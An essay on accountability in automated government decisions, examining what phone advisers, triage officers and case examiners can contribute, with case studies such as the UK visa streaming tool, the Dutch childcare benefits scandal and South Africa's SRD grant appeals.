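Many people think contact with an official is valuable. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) sets out several arguments for this view. One is the long legal tradition that everyone should have their own day in court. Another is that people need to explain and justify what they do, so an agency that denies someone that chance damages their self-worth even if its decision is right. A more practical argument comes from Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice, which associates the opportunity to be heard with greater compliance with the law afterwards, although other researchers have recently challenged the evidence.

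Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is not persuaded that any of this justifies a right to a human decision. The dignity argument assumes that people respect us more than machines do, which may be false in a mass system like welfare. A claimant might have to describe their failings to a powerful stranger who judges them in a few minutes and may dislike them. An impersonal machine could be less humiliating. Huq suspects the remaining wish for a human is "little more than an aesthetic preference", one our children may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a response to Huq, also says public preferences for human decisions may weaken over time. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right has failed, on dignity as well as accuracy, but wants the law to foster human agency by other means.

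These are good objections to making everyone face a human judge, but they are much weaker against a phone line, because claimants can use the website instead and the adviser isn't judging them. Some callers will still meet a rude or bored adviser, but that seems a reason to train advisers.

A more serious objection to contact with officials who have no power over the decision is that it only looks like accountability. The caller explains everything to a sympathetic listener, feels slightly better and doesn't appeal, and the agency never has to answer the complaint. If Tyler is right that being heard makes people readier to accept decisions, an agency could use kind advisers to get people to accept wrong ones. Such contact would harm claimants, who might have been better off staying angry and going to a tribunal.

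Ranchordás tries to avoid this by asking for "meaningful" contact. On this view, citizens have no right to deal with a public servant in person every time, but a life-changing decision calls for more than an automated email, and hotlines should give real assistance. Officials should also show empathy, meaning the ability to understand a situation from several perspectives. After a decision, empathy could include forgiving a missed deadline, holding an extra hearing or making the agency prove the allegations its software generates.

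Critics worry that empathy makes decisions less predictable and gives officials more discretion, which could lead to favouritism. Ranchordás replies that the law can set limits, and cites research in which caseworkers' empathy often depended on how citizens approached them. That finding seems to me as much a reason for concern as for comfort, since polite and articulate people would do best. Most of these remedies also need somebody with the authority to grant them. An adviser can notice that a caller was in hospital when the deadline passed, but can't extend it.

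### Who supplies the missing facts

Contact has a stronger justification if it makes decisions more accurate. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Software can't correct for a missing fact, and sometimes only the claimant knows that fact.

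Huq gives several reasons not to build a general right on her case. People with no good grounds will also appeal, and a human reviewer will believe some of them. Wealth, education and class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits are. And many benefits depend on a closed list of facts, so a new consideration the claimant raises may be legally irrelevant.

The last point doesn't help an agency whose facts are wrong. Income is on everyone's list, and the caller whose job has ended is saying the agency has the wrong figure. Huq accepts that flawed records cause such errors and that agencies may have financial reasons not to fix them. The worry about undeserving appeals applies to reviewers who can change the outcome, and an adviser who only takes notes can't wrongly restore anyone's payment. But who comes forward also affects the notes.

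Suppose that in one month of the example, 120 of the 200 wrongly flagged people phone the agency and half of them get through. An adviser who can only read the screen can tell these 60 callers what is about to happen, but can't restore their payments. If the adviser must also log disputes, the agency has a record of 60 disputes, but the payments are still not restored. It has no record of the other 140 people, because 80 never phoned and 60 couldn't get through.

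Some of the 800 correctly flagged people will phone too. If 80 of them do and half get through, the log will contain 100 disputes, of which 60 are justified. An examiner with time to check 100 flags would find 60 errors by working through the log, compared with about 20 by picking flags at random. The log loses this advantage if correctly flagged people are as likely to phone as wrongly flagged people. It would then contain 300 disputes, of which 60 are justified, the same one in five as among all flags.

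So a log helps the agency decide which cases to check first, but it doesn't measure the error rate, and it will miss mistakes that mostly affect people who don't phone. It can still reveal patterns. If 40 of the 60 justified disputes concern jobs that had already ended, the agency has good reason to check how old its wage data is. Lyons and colleagues point out that an ombudsman can investigate systemic problems that may not be visible in any individual case, and a log would give the ombudsman a starting point for such an investigation.

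### What an adviser can answer for

An adviser can fairly be held accountable for the accuracy of what they tell callers. This includes admitting that they do not know the reason for a flag if the screen does not show one. If an adviser guesses that the flag will probably be cleared without any action, the claimant may miss the deadline for an appeal.

The adviser can also be held accountable for recording what the caller said and passing it on. "Customer unhappy with decision" is a bad note if the caller said that the job ended on 3 March and offered to send the termination letter. A good note is not much better if it arrives on day 15. An adviser who has heard the same story from five callers in a week should probably also mention it to a supervisor, even if no rule requires this.

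It would be unfair to hold the adviser to account for the outcome. In the Michigan case, the district court dismissed the claims against Singleton because she had not authorised, approved or knowingly gone along with the development of the agency's unconstitutional policies. That ruling was about legal liability, so it doesn't settle whether her unit should have done more for the people who rang it. But the rule against transferring calls was agency policy, and whoever set it should defend it. Similarly, in the example, the manager who decides how many advisers to employ can answer for the 60 people who never got through, but the adviser can't.

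Logged disputes also make it harder for senior people to claim they didn't know about problems. Moffet-Massey testified that she was unaware of any "issues" with MiDAS beyond an occasional "hiccup", despite the bad press. A director who received a monthly count of disputes, with the reasons callers gave, would find it hard to say the same. In the example, if the senior owner didn't know about the 60 disputes on file, they would have to explain why.

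## What does the power to change a case's route contribute?

The triage officer is the first person in the example who can act on the disputes in the adviser's log, because they can move flagged renewals to manual review. The route a case takes affects how long an official spends on it, how long the person waits, and what the official expects to find in the file. Agencies still tend to describe this kind of sorting as administration, since somebody else makes the decision.

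### The UK's visa streaming tool

In 2015 the UK Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, began using a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications. The software put each application through a series of yes-or-no questions and rated it Green, Amber or Red for low, medium or high risk. An official then decided whether to issue the visa. Bolt, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined how this worked at two offices for *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017). The inspection team could see case files and internal statistics. The table gives Croydon's figures for visit visas in January and February 2017, with the daily benchmark for each colour.

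| Rating | Decisions expected per officer per day | Applications | Visas issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 96.4% |
| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 81.1% |
| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 48.6% |

Over a normal working day, these benchmarks work out to about six minutes for a Green application and about 18 for a Red one. Amber and Red applications also got extra checks, such as verifying documents or phoning the applicant's claimed employer. Staff at Croydon recalled that temporarily deleting a single question once turned some Green applications Amber, which made more work for the office. Those applicants faced more scrutiny even though nothing about them had changed.

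The rating also affected which of the officers' decisions managers checked. Managers had to review any refusal of a Green case or approval of a Red one, but normally didn't have to review decisions that followed the rating. Croydon's officers made more than 3,600 decisions that went against the rating in the two months, and the office had five managers instead of the agreed eight, so each would have had about 720 to review.

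Bolt was concerned about confirmation bias, an unconscious tendency to overlook evidence that contradicts the rating. Managers told the inspectors that the rating was only an indicator of risk. But when the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions.

A Green rating also left less to check afterwards. Guidance told officers not to keep copies of the documents when they approved a Green application, and inspectors found the same generic note, with slight variations, in 13 Croydon files. The note recorded that the officer was satisfied but gave no reasons specific to the applicant.

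The gap between 96% and 49% could exist even if the colours didn't sway the officers, because if the tool sorted applications well, careful officers would refuse more of the riskier ones anyway. The officers didn't just follow the colours. Among applications to settle in the UK, Croydon approved 72% of those rated Red and only 63% of those rated Amber. To measure the effect of the rating, the Home Office would have had to show officers the same applications with different colours or none, and Bolt doesn't report any such test.

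The Home Office suspended the tool in 2020 after legal action by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. Critics had said the tool fast-tracked white applicants. The department replaced it with an "interim workflow routing solution". *An inspection of visit visa operations*, published a few years later by the same inspectorate (ICIBI), found that the replacement appeared to comply with equality law.

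### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

How much an official can do by moving cases depends on details that agencies rarely publicise. These include which staff may move a case and where to, whether they must give a reason, whether the system logs the move, and whether moves are limited in number. Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), is unusually well documented because campaigners obtained its training guides, with many redactions, through freedom of information requests. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still lists it among the tools that the immigration system is trialling or using.

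IPIC applies fixed rules to the records of people who may be liable to detention or removal from the UK, then recommends an enforcement action, such as preparing someone's removal. A caseworker accepts or rejects the recommendation. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a campaign group's complaint to the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes what each choice involves. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on an earlier request for documents, gives the Home Office's own account.

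| | Accepting | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | None | A reason, usually from a menu |
| Time to change one's mind, in at least three versions of the tool | 5 days | 20 days |
| Further work | Enter the action in the main casework system | Update other systems so that the recommendation doesn't come back |

Privacy International calls features like these "design nudges" that encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The Home Office replies that it has no targets for acceptances or rejections, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that accepting one doesn't by itself trigger any action. Privacy International says in its complaint that acceptance leads to action, but according to one of the training guides it quotes, a caseworker who accepts a recommendation to let someone report online still has to set this up. The regulator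 accepted the Home Office's explanation, but it was ruling on whether the department could withhold documents, not on how caseworkers behave.

The extra work of accepting makes the imbalance smaller than it first appears but doesn't remove it, because only a caseworker who disagrees has to explain why. Gualdi and Cordella describe the same pattern in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making*, where officials using the visa streaming tool had to justify departing from its rating but not agreeing with it. An official with a long queue will notice the difference, even if it is only a minute per case.

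The Home Office has a sensible motive for asking only about rejections, since the reasons help it find faults in its rules and data, according to the IPIC guides. But a caseworker who studied a file before accepting leaves the same record as one who didn't open it. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of acceptances would fix this with little extra work. It is less clear why a caseworker has four times as long to change a rejection to an acceptance as to do the opposite, though the Home Office may simply want accepted cases to move on.

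Caseworkers can also put a recommendation on hold, for example to ask a manager for advice. The recommendation then waits until somebody accepts or rejects it, so a hold doesn't change its route. People with "manager" access, which refers to software permissions rather than rank, have more control over routes. They set up the working groups, assign caseworkers to them and choose which enforcement action each group handles. In some versions, users can also filter the recommendations by age or nationality. A single filter could affect far more people than one caseworker's rejections, so whoever sets it should have to give a reason.

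The Home Office says that IPIC only suggests which cases to work on first and makes no decisions about anyone's application or bail. Even if that is true, the order of work seems to strongly affect what happens to people, judging by the department's reason for keeping the criteria secret. It told the regulator that people who knew the criteria could make their case "extremely low priority" and so effectively evade enforcement.

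### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department designed its triage of visitor visa applications to avoid some of these problems. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the government's published assessment of the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The software sorts applications into tiers by complexity and, for some routine applications, decides that the applicant is eligible. Only an officer can refuse an application, and an officer still checks whether anyone the software found eligible is admissible to Canada.

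According to the government's assessment, the officers don't know the triage rules and don't receive the software's analysis of an application. This should protect them from the confirmation bias that worried Bolt, unless they can tell the tier from the pile a file arrives in. But an officer who doesn't know why an application is in the complex tier will struggle to notice that it shouldn't be there. The assessment mentions a log of overrides, but Das and colleagues found that much of the supporting documentation was not public.

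Explanations of the model don't seem to reach the officers who handle applications or the people who make them. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model, a decision tree, and recommended experimenting with more complex methods. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. Yet the officers don't see its rules, and applicants on Reddit were trying to work out from one another's refusals how much money they needed in the bank.

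Since the software can't refuse anyone, the worst it can do to an applicant directly is make them wait. The government rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Das and colleagues think this rating overlooks the harm of delay, and point out that the quickest decisions go to people whose applications were already straightforward. One pregnant poster wanted her parents with her for a birth due in November. A visa that arrived in December would have been too late for the birth, but it would count as correct in an audit of decisions.

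The Reddit posts are weak evidence about how often this happens. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts collected belonged to the topics specific to visitor visas, and people with problems are more likely to post. One person reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390, but the posts don't show how much of any delay came from the triage. The department could find out by comparing waiting times for similar applications in different tiers. Until it does, no official has to account for the time an application loses in the wrong tier.

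### How often officials depart from the software

Officials in Poland and in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, both had the power to depart from a computer's classification, but they used it very differently.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-scored interview to place unemployed people in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Those in the third could get very little. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The explanations included a lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland later abandoned the system.

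In Allegheny County, staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county will investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a risk score based on administrative records. Reports with the highest scores are investigated by default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise. The hotline decision mainly affects the case's route, because it determines whether a family is investigated but not what the investigation will conclude.

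De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a technical fault that had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. They compared the displayed scores with those the tool should have displayed, and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The workers hadn't been told which scores were wrong, but they knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account.

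In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions at the same hotline. The difference between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children was 9% with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the scores alone. In interviews, workers described looking at a family's whole situation and allowing for the tool's limitations. The 20% is hypothetical, since the county never ran the hotline on scores alone, and a smaller disparity doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better. The findings on accuracy were less clear-cut.

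Working conditions probably explain much of the contrast with Poland. The hotline workers had information that the tool lacked, and their job was to weigh it. A Polish clerk who was short of time and worried about a superior's reaction had the same formal power but much less reason to use it. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a different child welfare agency, in the American Midwest, and similarly concluded in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* that algorithms can support caseworkers' discretion if the agency's procedures fully support it too.

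### What a few departures can do

An agency may limit how often officials depart from the software's recommendations, either to save money or to keep decisions consistent. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) models such a limit. A senior decision-maker chooses an algorithm that reflects certain values, and an official reviews its recommendations and may change only a small share of them.

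They tested this on a standard dataset of 506 Boston housing records, using an algorithm that predicted whether home values in an area were above or below the median. The algorithm was designed to be accurate, but with one penalty if the areas it put in the upper group differed from the average in their share of Black residents, and another if they differed in their property tax rate. The weights on these penalties, 0.5 and 0.25, represented the senior decision-maker's values. The researchers found that a wide range of other weights would have led to the same decisions in at least 99% of cases. So by changing about five of the 506 decisions, an overseer could have produced the results of an algorithm with quite different priorities.

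Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that even a 1% allowance transfers some power to the overseer. But if very different weights lead to almost the same decisions, the weights may not have mattered much, and changing five decisions would have had little effect on the overall result.

Their second experiment is more relevant to triage. The overseer now corrected randomly chosen recommendations to match the true home values. As corrections increased, the results tended to get worse on both fairness measures, which the researchers attribute to bias in the data. An official who fixes individual errors can therefore undermine fairness that can only be judged across all the cases. The effect of the same number of corrections also varied widely between runs, depending on which cases the overseer corrected. No real officials took part, and housing records differ greatly from benefit claims, but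 the same arithmetic would apply to both. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest giving overseers running statistics on everyone's decisions so that they can see the overall pattern.

### The triage officer's 150 moves

Suppose the triage officer in the example can move 150 of the month's 1,000 flagged cases to manual review. The other 850 stay on the 14-day countdown. If the officer picks the 150 at random, about 30 of them will be wrong flags, since one flag in five is wrong.

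The officer could instead start with the adviser's log, which contains 100 disputes. Of these, 60 are justified, though nobody yet knows which. The officer moves all 100 and picks the remaining 50 at random from the other 900 flags. Because 140 of those 900 are wrong, the 50 should include about eight wrong flags. In total, the officer moves at least 60 wrong flags, and probably about 68.

| | Random choice | Disputes first |
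|---|---|---|
| Cases moved | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong flags moved | about 30 | about 68 |
| Wrong flags still on the countdown | about 170 | about 132 |
| Share of all wrong flags moved | 15% | 34% |
| Share of all correct flags moved | 15% | 10% |

Putting disputes first more than doubles the number of wrongly flagged people whose payments continue while they wait for a review. It also cuts the number of correctly flagged people who keep receiving money in the meantime from 120 to about 82. The officer only needs access to the log before the payments stop, not skill in judging evidence. The method favours people who phone, so it would be wise to keep some of the 150 moves for cases that nobody has disputed.

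If each move counts as an override, the override rate is 15% of flagged cases in both columns, so an auditor who saw only that figure couldn't tell the two methods apart. A low rate is just as hard to interpret. If the agency improved its data match until only 10 flags in 1,000 were wrong, an officer who made no mistakes would move 1% of flagged cases. The Polish clerks' rate would be no cause for concern if the profiles were right more than 99% of the time. The explanations for their rate are the worrying evidence, because fear of a superior has nothing to do with whether a profile is correct.

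High rates can mislead too. Croydon's officers approved nearly half of the applications rated Red, which could mean that they judged each one carefully or that the Red rating was a poor guide. An agency usually doesn't know which outputs are wrong, unlike researchers running experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a system even when other information shows that it is wrong.

An agency learns more by comparing how often officials depart from the software when it is wrong with how often they do so when it is right. De-Arteaga and colleagues could make this comparison in Allegheny County because of the fault. In the example, both rates are 15% under random choice. If disputes come first, officials depart from the software 34% of the time when it is wrong and 10% when it is right. An agency can obtain such figures without a fault by having someone re-examine a random sample of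 cases, including some that nobody moved.

### What the triage officer can answer for

A forum can fairly ask the triage officer why a case took the path it did. If the officer moved the case, the log should show when, where to and why. If the officer left it on the countdown despite a dispute on file, the forum can reasonably ask about that too. Writing a reason for each of the 850 cases left alone would take up most of the time available for sorting. Writing one line for each disputed case left where it was would take much less, and it would avoid IPIC's imbalance, in which only those who depart from the software have to explain themselves.

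The officer can also answer for treating similar cases alike. If two claimants with the same reason code both reported that a job had ended, and only one got a manual review, the officer should be able to say how the cases differed. Having no moves left is an acceptable reason if it's true, but the officer may then be asked how they used them. When several officers share the work, each can be consistent while similar claimants are treated differently by different officers, and only a supervisor who sees all their moves can answer for that.

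The officer can't fairly answer for what the reviewer decides afterwards, or for a review queue that doesn't pause the countdown. It also isn't the officer's fault if the adviser's notes stay in the phone system instead of reaching the triage screen. Without them, the officer has little choice but to pick cases more or less at random, and will catch about 30 wrong flags instead of 68. Whoever designed the two systems should explain why the notes weren't passed on.

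The officer doesn't set the limit of 150 moves a month either. With 200 wrong flags a month, even an officer who never moved a correctly flagged case would have to leave 50 wrongly flagged people on the countdown. The officer can be expected to tell the senior owner when the moves have run out and disputes that look justified are still coming in. The senior owner then has to defend the limit or raise it.

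## What does inspecting the evidence contribute?

Moving 150 flagged renewals to manual review keeps 150 people's payments going for a while, but it doesn't identify which flags are wrong. The case examiner has to do that, and how well they can depends on what information the agency shows them and how much time it allows for each file.

### Four things an official might see

The claimant whose job ended on 3 March was flagged because of a wage record for the previous quarter. The agency could show the examiner any of four things.

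| What the examiner sees | In this case | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | "Income above limit" | Almost none |
| An explanation of the model | The recorded wages put the case over the limit | A bad rule, or a factor that shouldn't count |
| The data used in the case | Wages from one employer, October to December | A record that is old, incomplete or about someone else |
| The original records, or the claimant's own account | A termination letter dated 3 March | A fact that the data never contained |

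An explanation of the model shows how the software got from its inputs to its output. Even a perfectly accurate explanation can fail to help this claimant, because the software correctly found that the recorded wages were over the limit, and the mistake is in the record. Officials could likewise have explained truthfully that Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income across the year, but that would not have made the resulting debts correct.

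To find a factual error, the examiner usually has to compare the data the software used with other evidence, though the data alone are sometimes enough, for instance if the wage record carries another person's date of birth. In this case the data show only that the record is old, which is a reason to ask whether the claimant still has the job. The answer is in the letter or in the adviser's note of the phone call, and some legal systems require the agency to look for it.

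Explanations are still useful for identifying objectionable factors in a score. An examiner who learns that a claimant's nationality raised a risk score can object to that, even if the file records the nationality correctly.

An explanation of the model is also different from the reasons for a decision. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) discusses a Danish parent who seeks compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. If the municipality refuses because the illness isn't serious enough, its reasons have to connect the facts about the child to the test in the statute. A list of the model's weights wouldn't make that connection, but a caseworker can make it without ever having seen inside the model. Olsen and colleagues would therefore hold software to the standard that already applies to human officials. They propose an "administrative Turing test",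 which permits algorithmic decisions only when a caseworker can't immediately tell them from human ones.

That seems right about the purpose of giving reasons, but the test can miss factual errors. A caseworker who compares only the letters will pass two equally well-written refusals that rest on the same wrong diagnosis, because someone has to read the medical records to find the error.

### When a summary replaces the file

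AI summaries make it harder to know which of the four things an official has seen. A summary of a file is software output, though it looks like the file's contents, and the official has to open the original to check it.

*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports a near miss of this kind from English-style local government, where councils run most social care. One of the 17 interviewees described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different". According to the interviewee, if the social worker hadn't read it, the person concerned might not have got the right care plan. This account is second-hand and can't show how often such errors occur or how often staff miss them. In this case, the social worker caught the error because she read the summary and presumably knew the case well enough to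 see that it was wrong. A colleague with only the summary to go on might well have accepted it.

Omissions are harder to catch than strange additions. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a system that helps UK planning officers remove personal information from documents before publication. It lists the names, addresses, signatures and other details it finds, and the officer confirms each item before the system redacts it. In a controlled test on planning documents from two authorities, the system found 97% of names and 92% of signatures. The other 8% of signatures weren't on the list, so an officer who checked every item on it but didn't read the document itself would still have published them.

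In the same test, the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35, and users accepted 92% of the system's suggestions. The figures come from a trial before live use, and they can't show whether people read the documents as closely as before. If some of the 30 seconds saved had been spent reading, the acceptance rate doesn't measure the effect of losing that time.

### Do people notice when the software is wrong?

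Access to evidence is of little use if people follow the software regardless. This concern has a long history in medicine and aviation. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of software that advises clinicians and found that those given wrong advice were 26% more likely to make an incorrect decision than those given none.

Green and Chen ran the best-known experiments on risk scores. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Some also saw a risk score. Those who did still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate either they or the score had been. Showing the score also led to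 higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

In a second study the same year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen added loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the score, including one with an explanation. Some of these improved people's predictions, but none led participants to rely on the score more when it was performing well and less when it was performing badly.

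The participants were members of the public working for small payments, and judges or benefits examiners may do better. A more basic limit is that participants had only the profile, so they couldn't call a defendant's employer or discover that a conviction belonged to someone else. The experiments are therefore evidence about how people weigh a score against a few given facts, but they provide little evidence about whether an official with the records would discover that one of those facts was false. The Allegheny County hotline workers, who did better with wrong scores, could compare the scores with the caller's allegations.

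*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested public-sector decisions more directly, through three experiments in the Netherlands with 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs using a prediction and other information that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the expert in any of the three experiments.

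This is reassuring only about whether people defer more to algorithms than to experts. The experiments can't rule out that people defer too much to both equally, which would show no difference in the comparison and leave the claimant no better off.

The second experiment also tested "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants did this whether the advice came from software or a person, but the civil servants in the third experiment did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this was because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, described below, had just made officials alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants could also have behaved differently for other reasons, and nobody knows how long such alertness lasts. They were also answering a survey about an invented teacher, without the pressure of a queue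 of cases.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with AI recommendations. One version of the AI discriminated by gender and another was programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

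An official who sees one applicant at a time cannot notice that a system favours men. The result is therefore a strong argument against relying on case-by-case review to catch discrimination. It is much weaker evidence about whether such review catches outdated wage records, which do show up in single cases.

### What explanations and better screens can do

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations often disappoint in experiments because an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify that the answer is correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues had found something similar in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. When a maze was hard, explanations that made the suggested route easier to check reduced people's tendency to accept wrong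 answers.

Everything needed to check a route through a maze, however, is on the screen. A benefits examiner who traces the software's reasoning arrives at a wage figure, but the evidence that the figure is wrong may be in a letter at the claimant's home. An agency would therefore probably do better to spend less on explaining the model and more on showing the source, the date and the claimant's dispute next to the figure, with a quick way to request the missing document.

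A better interface can also make checking less tedious. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI study assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments made any difference. After the researchers changed the interface, a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the task more stimulating, and tutors valued being able to share cases with one another. But they remained unsure whether their comments mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can fix this if overseers never learn what effect their interventions have.

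A benefits office has much higher stakes and much larger caseloads than a statistics course with eight tutors. Still, most oversight experiments last less than an hour, which is too short for boredom to set in. An examiner whose findings are only advisory, and who never learns what happened to them, is in much the same position as the tutors.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office, where officials reviewed files by hand, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024), an account of a parliamentary inquiry, reports that between 2004 and 2019 parents had their childcare benefit stopped and had to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over very small mistakes.

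For part of that time, software chose which files officials examined. The benefits office used a risk model for rent and childcare benefits from April 2013 to November 2019, according to a letter to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. The model scored new applications and changes for the risk of errors. Those with the highest scores could go to an official for manual handling, and the office postponed payment until the official had finished. People who had asked for a change to an existing benefit continued to receive the old amount in the meantime, according to a report published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024).

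Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) reports that the office did not tell the official reviewing an application why the model had given it a high score. The official could look for mistakes in the file, but had to guess what the suspicion was about.

Canada's visa officers don't see the triage software's analysis either, but as a group they handle both routine and complex applications. In the Dutch office, by contrast, the model sent officials the files with the highest scores, so receiving a file suggested that something might be wrong with it. Having that suspicion without the reasons for it is arguably the worst combination, because an official who doesn't know what to look for may keep looking until they find something, and they usually will in a thick file of childcare invoices.

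Knowing the score wouldn't have helped much. In another letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the ministry told parliament that an individual score revealed little about the chance of selection, because that chance depended on how everyone else had scored. Some staff saw the scores anyway. A review in Officiële bekendmakingen found that the office had systematically shared risk scores and parts of the model with a separate screening team, and had used them to select addresses for joint inspections with other agencies.

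Knowing the reasons could have helped a great deal. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the office shut the model down for good that month. An explanation of the model can reveal this kind of error, which doesn't show up in the applicant's invoices. If officials had seen nationality among the reasons for a high score, one of them might have objected years earlier.

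Even so, better information for the officials would not have prevented the scandal. The wrongful repayment demands began about nine years before the model was introduced. And when an official examined a file thoroughly and correctly found a small mistake, the rule could still lead to a ruinous demand for the full amount. An official can fairly answer for whether the mistake was really there. Those who chose to demand full repayment have to answer for that choice, and those who sent out files without reasons have to answer for leaving them out.

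### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In the Netherlands, officials had the file but did not know the reason for the suspicion. In South Africa, the tribunal that heard appeals about the country's largest emergency grant knew why an application had been refused, but it could not look at new evidence against the refusal.

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. It now pays about 8 million people R370 a month, less than half the official food poverty line. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) takes applications online and checks them automatically. It looks up each applicant in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks the banks how much money came into the applicant's account that month. Anything over R624 disqualifies the applicant.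 The deposit could be a temporary loan or money received for somebody else, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal. But under regulation 6(c), the applicant could not submit any evidence or information that SASSA hadn't received with the original application, and the application form had no place for anything except the answers it required. Someone refused because a cousin's wages had passed through their account could appeal, but could not send the tribunal a letter from the cousin. The tribunal could see the data used in the case, but could not consider the kind of evidence most likely to show that SASSA had misread them.

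The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules. Judge Leonard Twala (2025) of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for them in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow. Twala held regulation 6(c) unconstitutional and ordered the word "not" deleted, so that applicants may submit new evidence. He also struck down the rules that allowed the database and bank checks, and the rule that people could apply only online.

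Twala's reasoning on the databases is the most useful part for other agencies. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date and still listed people who had stopped working or studying. The government argued that applicants should keep their details current, which Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government. He also noted uncontested evidence that SASSA refused people because their names appeared on a database, without checking whether the entry was correct or why it was there.

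The number of people this affected is uncertain. The applicants relied on a 2021 report by researchers at a South African university unit and the Treasury. The researchers used a model of the labour market to estimate that using unemployment data one to two years old would wrongly reject about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. Checking a sample of refusals against people's actual circumstances would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done so.

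The judgment is not final. allAfrica reports that Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal because of the complexity and seriousness of the case. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, reserved its decision and had still not ruled on 25 November, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*.

The state's description of the appeal process at the hearing rather supports the applicants. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the state's lawyers said SASSA tells people why it refused them, people can then correct the relevant database, and the tribunal verifies their information against the databases. If the correction hasn't gone through, the tribunal will find the same error and refuse them again. The applicants' counsel, Jason Brickhill, said that people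 lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail. The government can't use this figure to show that its first decisions were right. Most appellants may not qualify, but an appeal that consults the same records would also fail nearly everyone whom those records describe wrongly.

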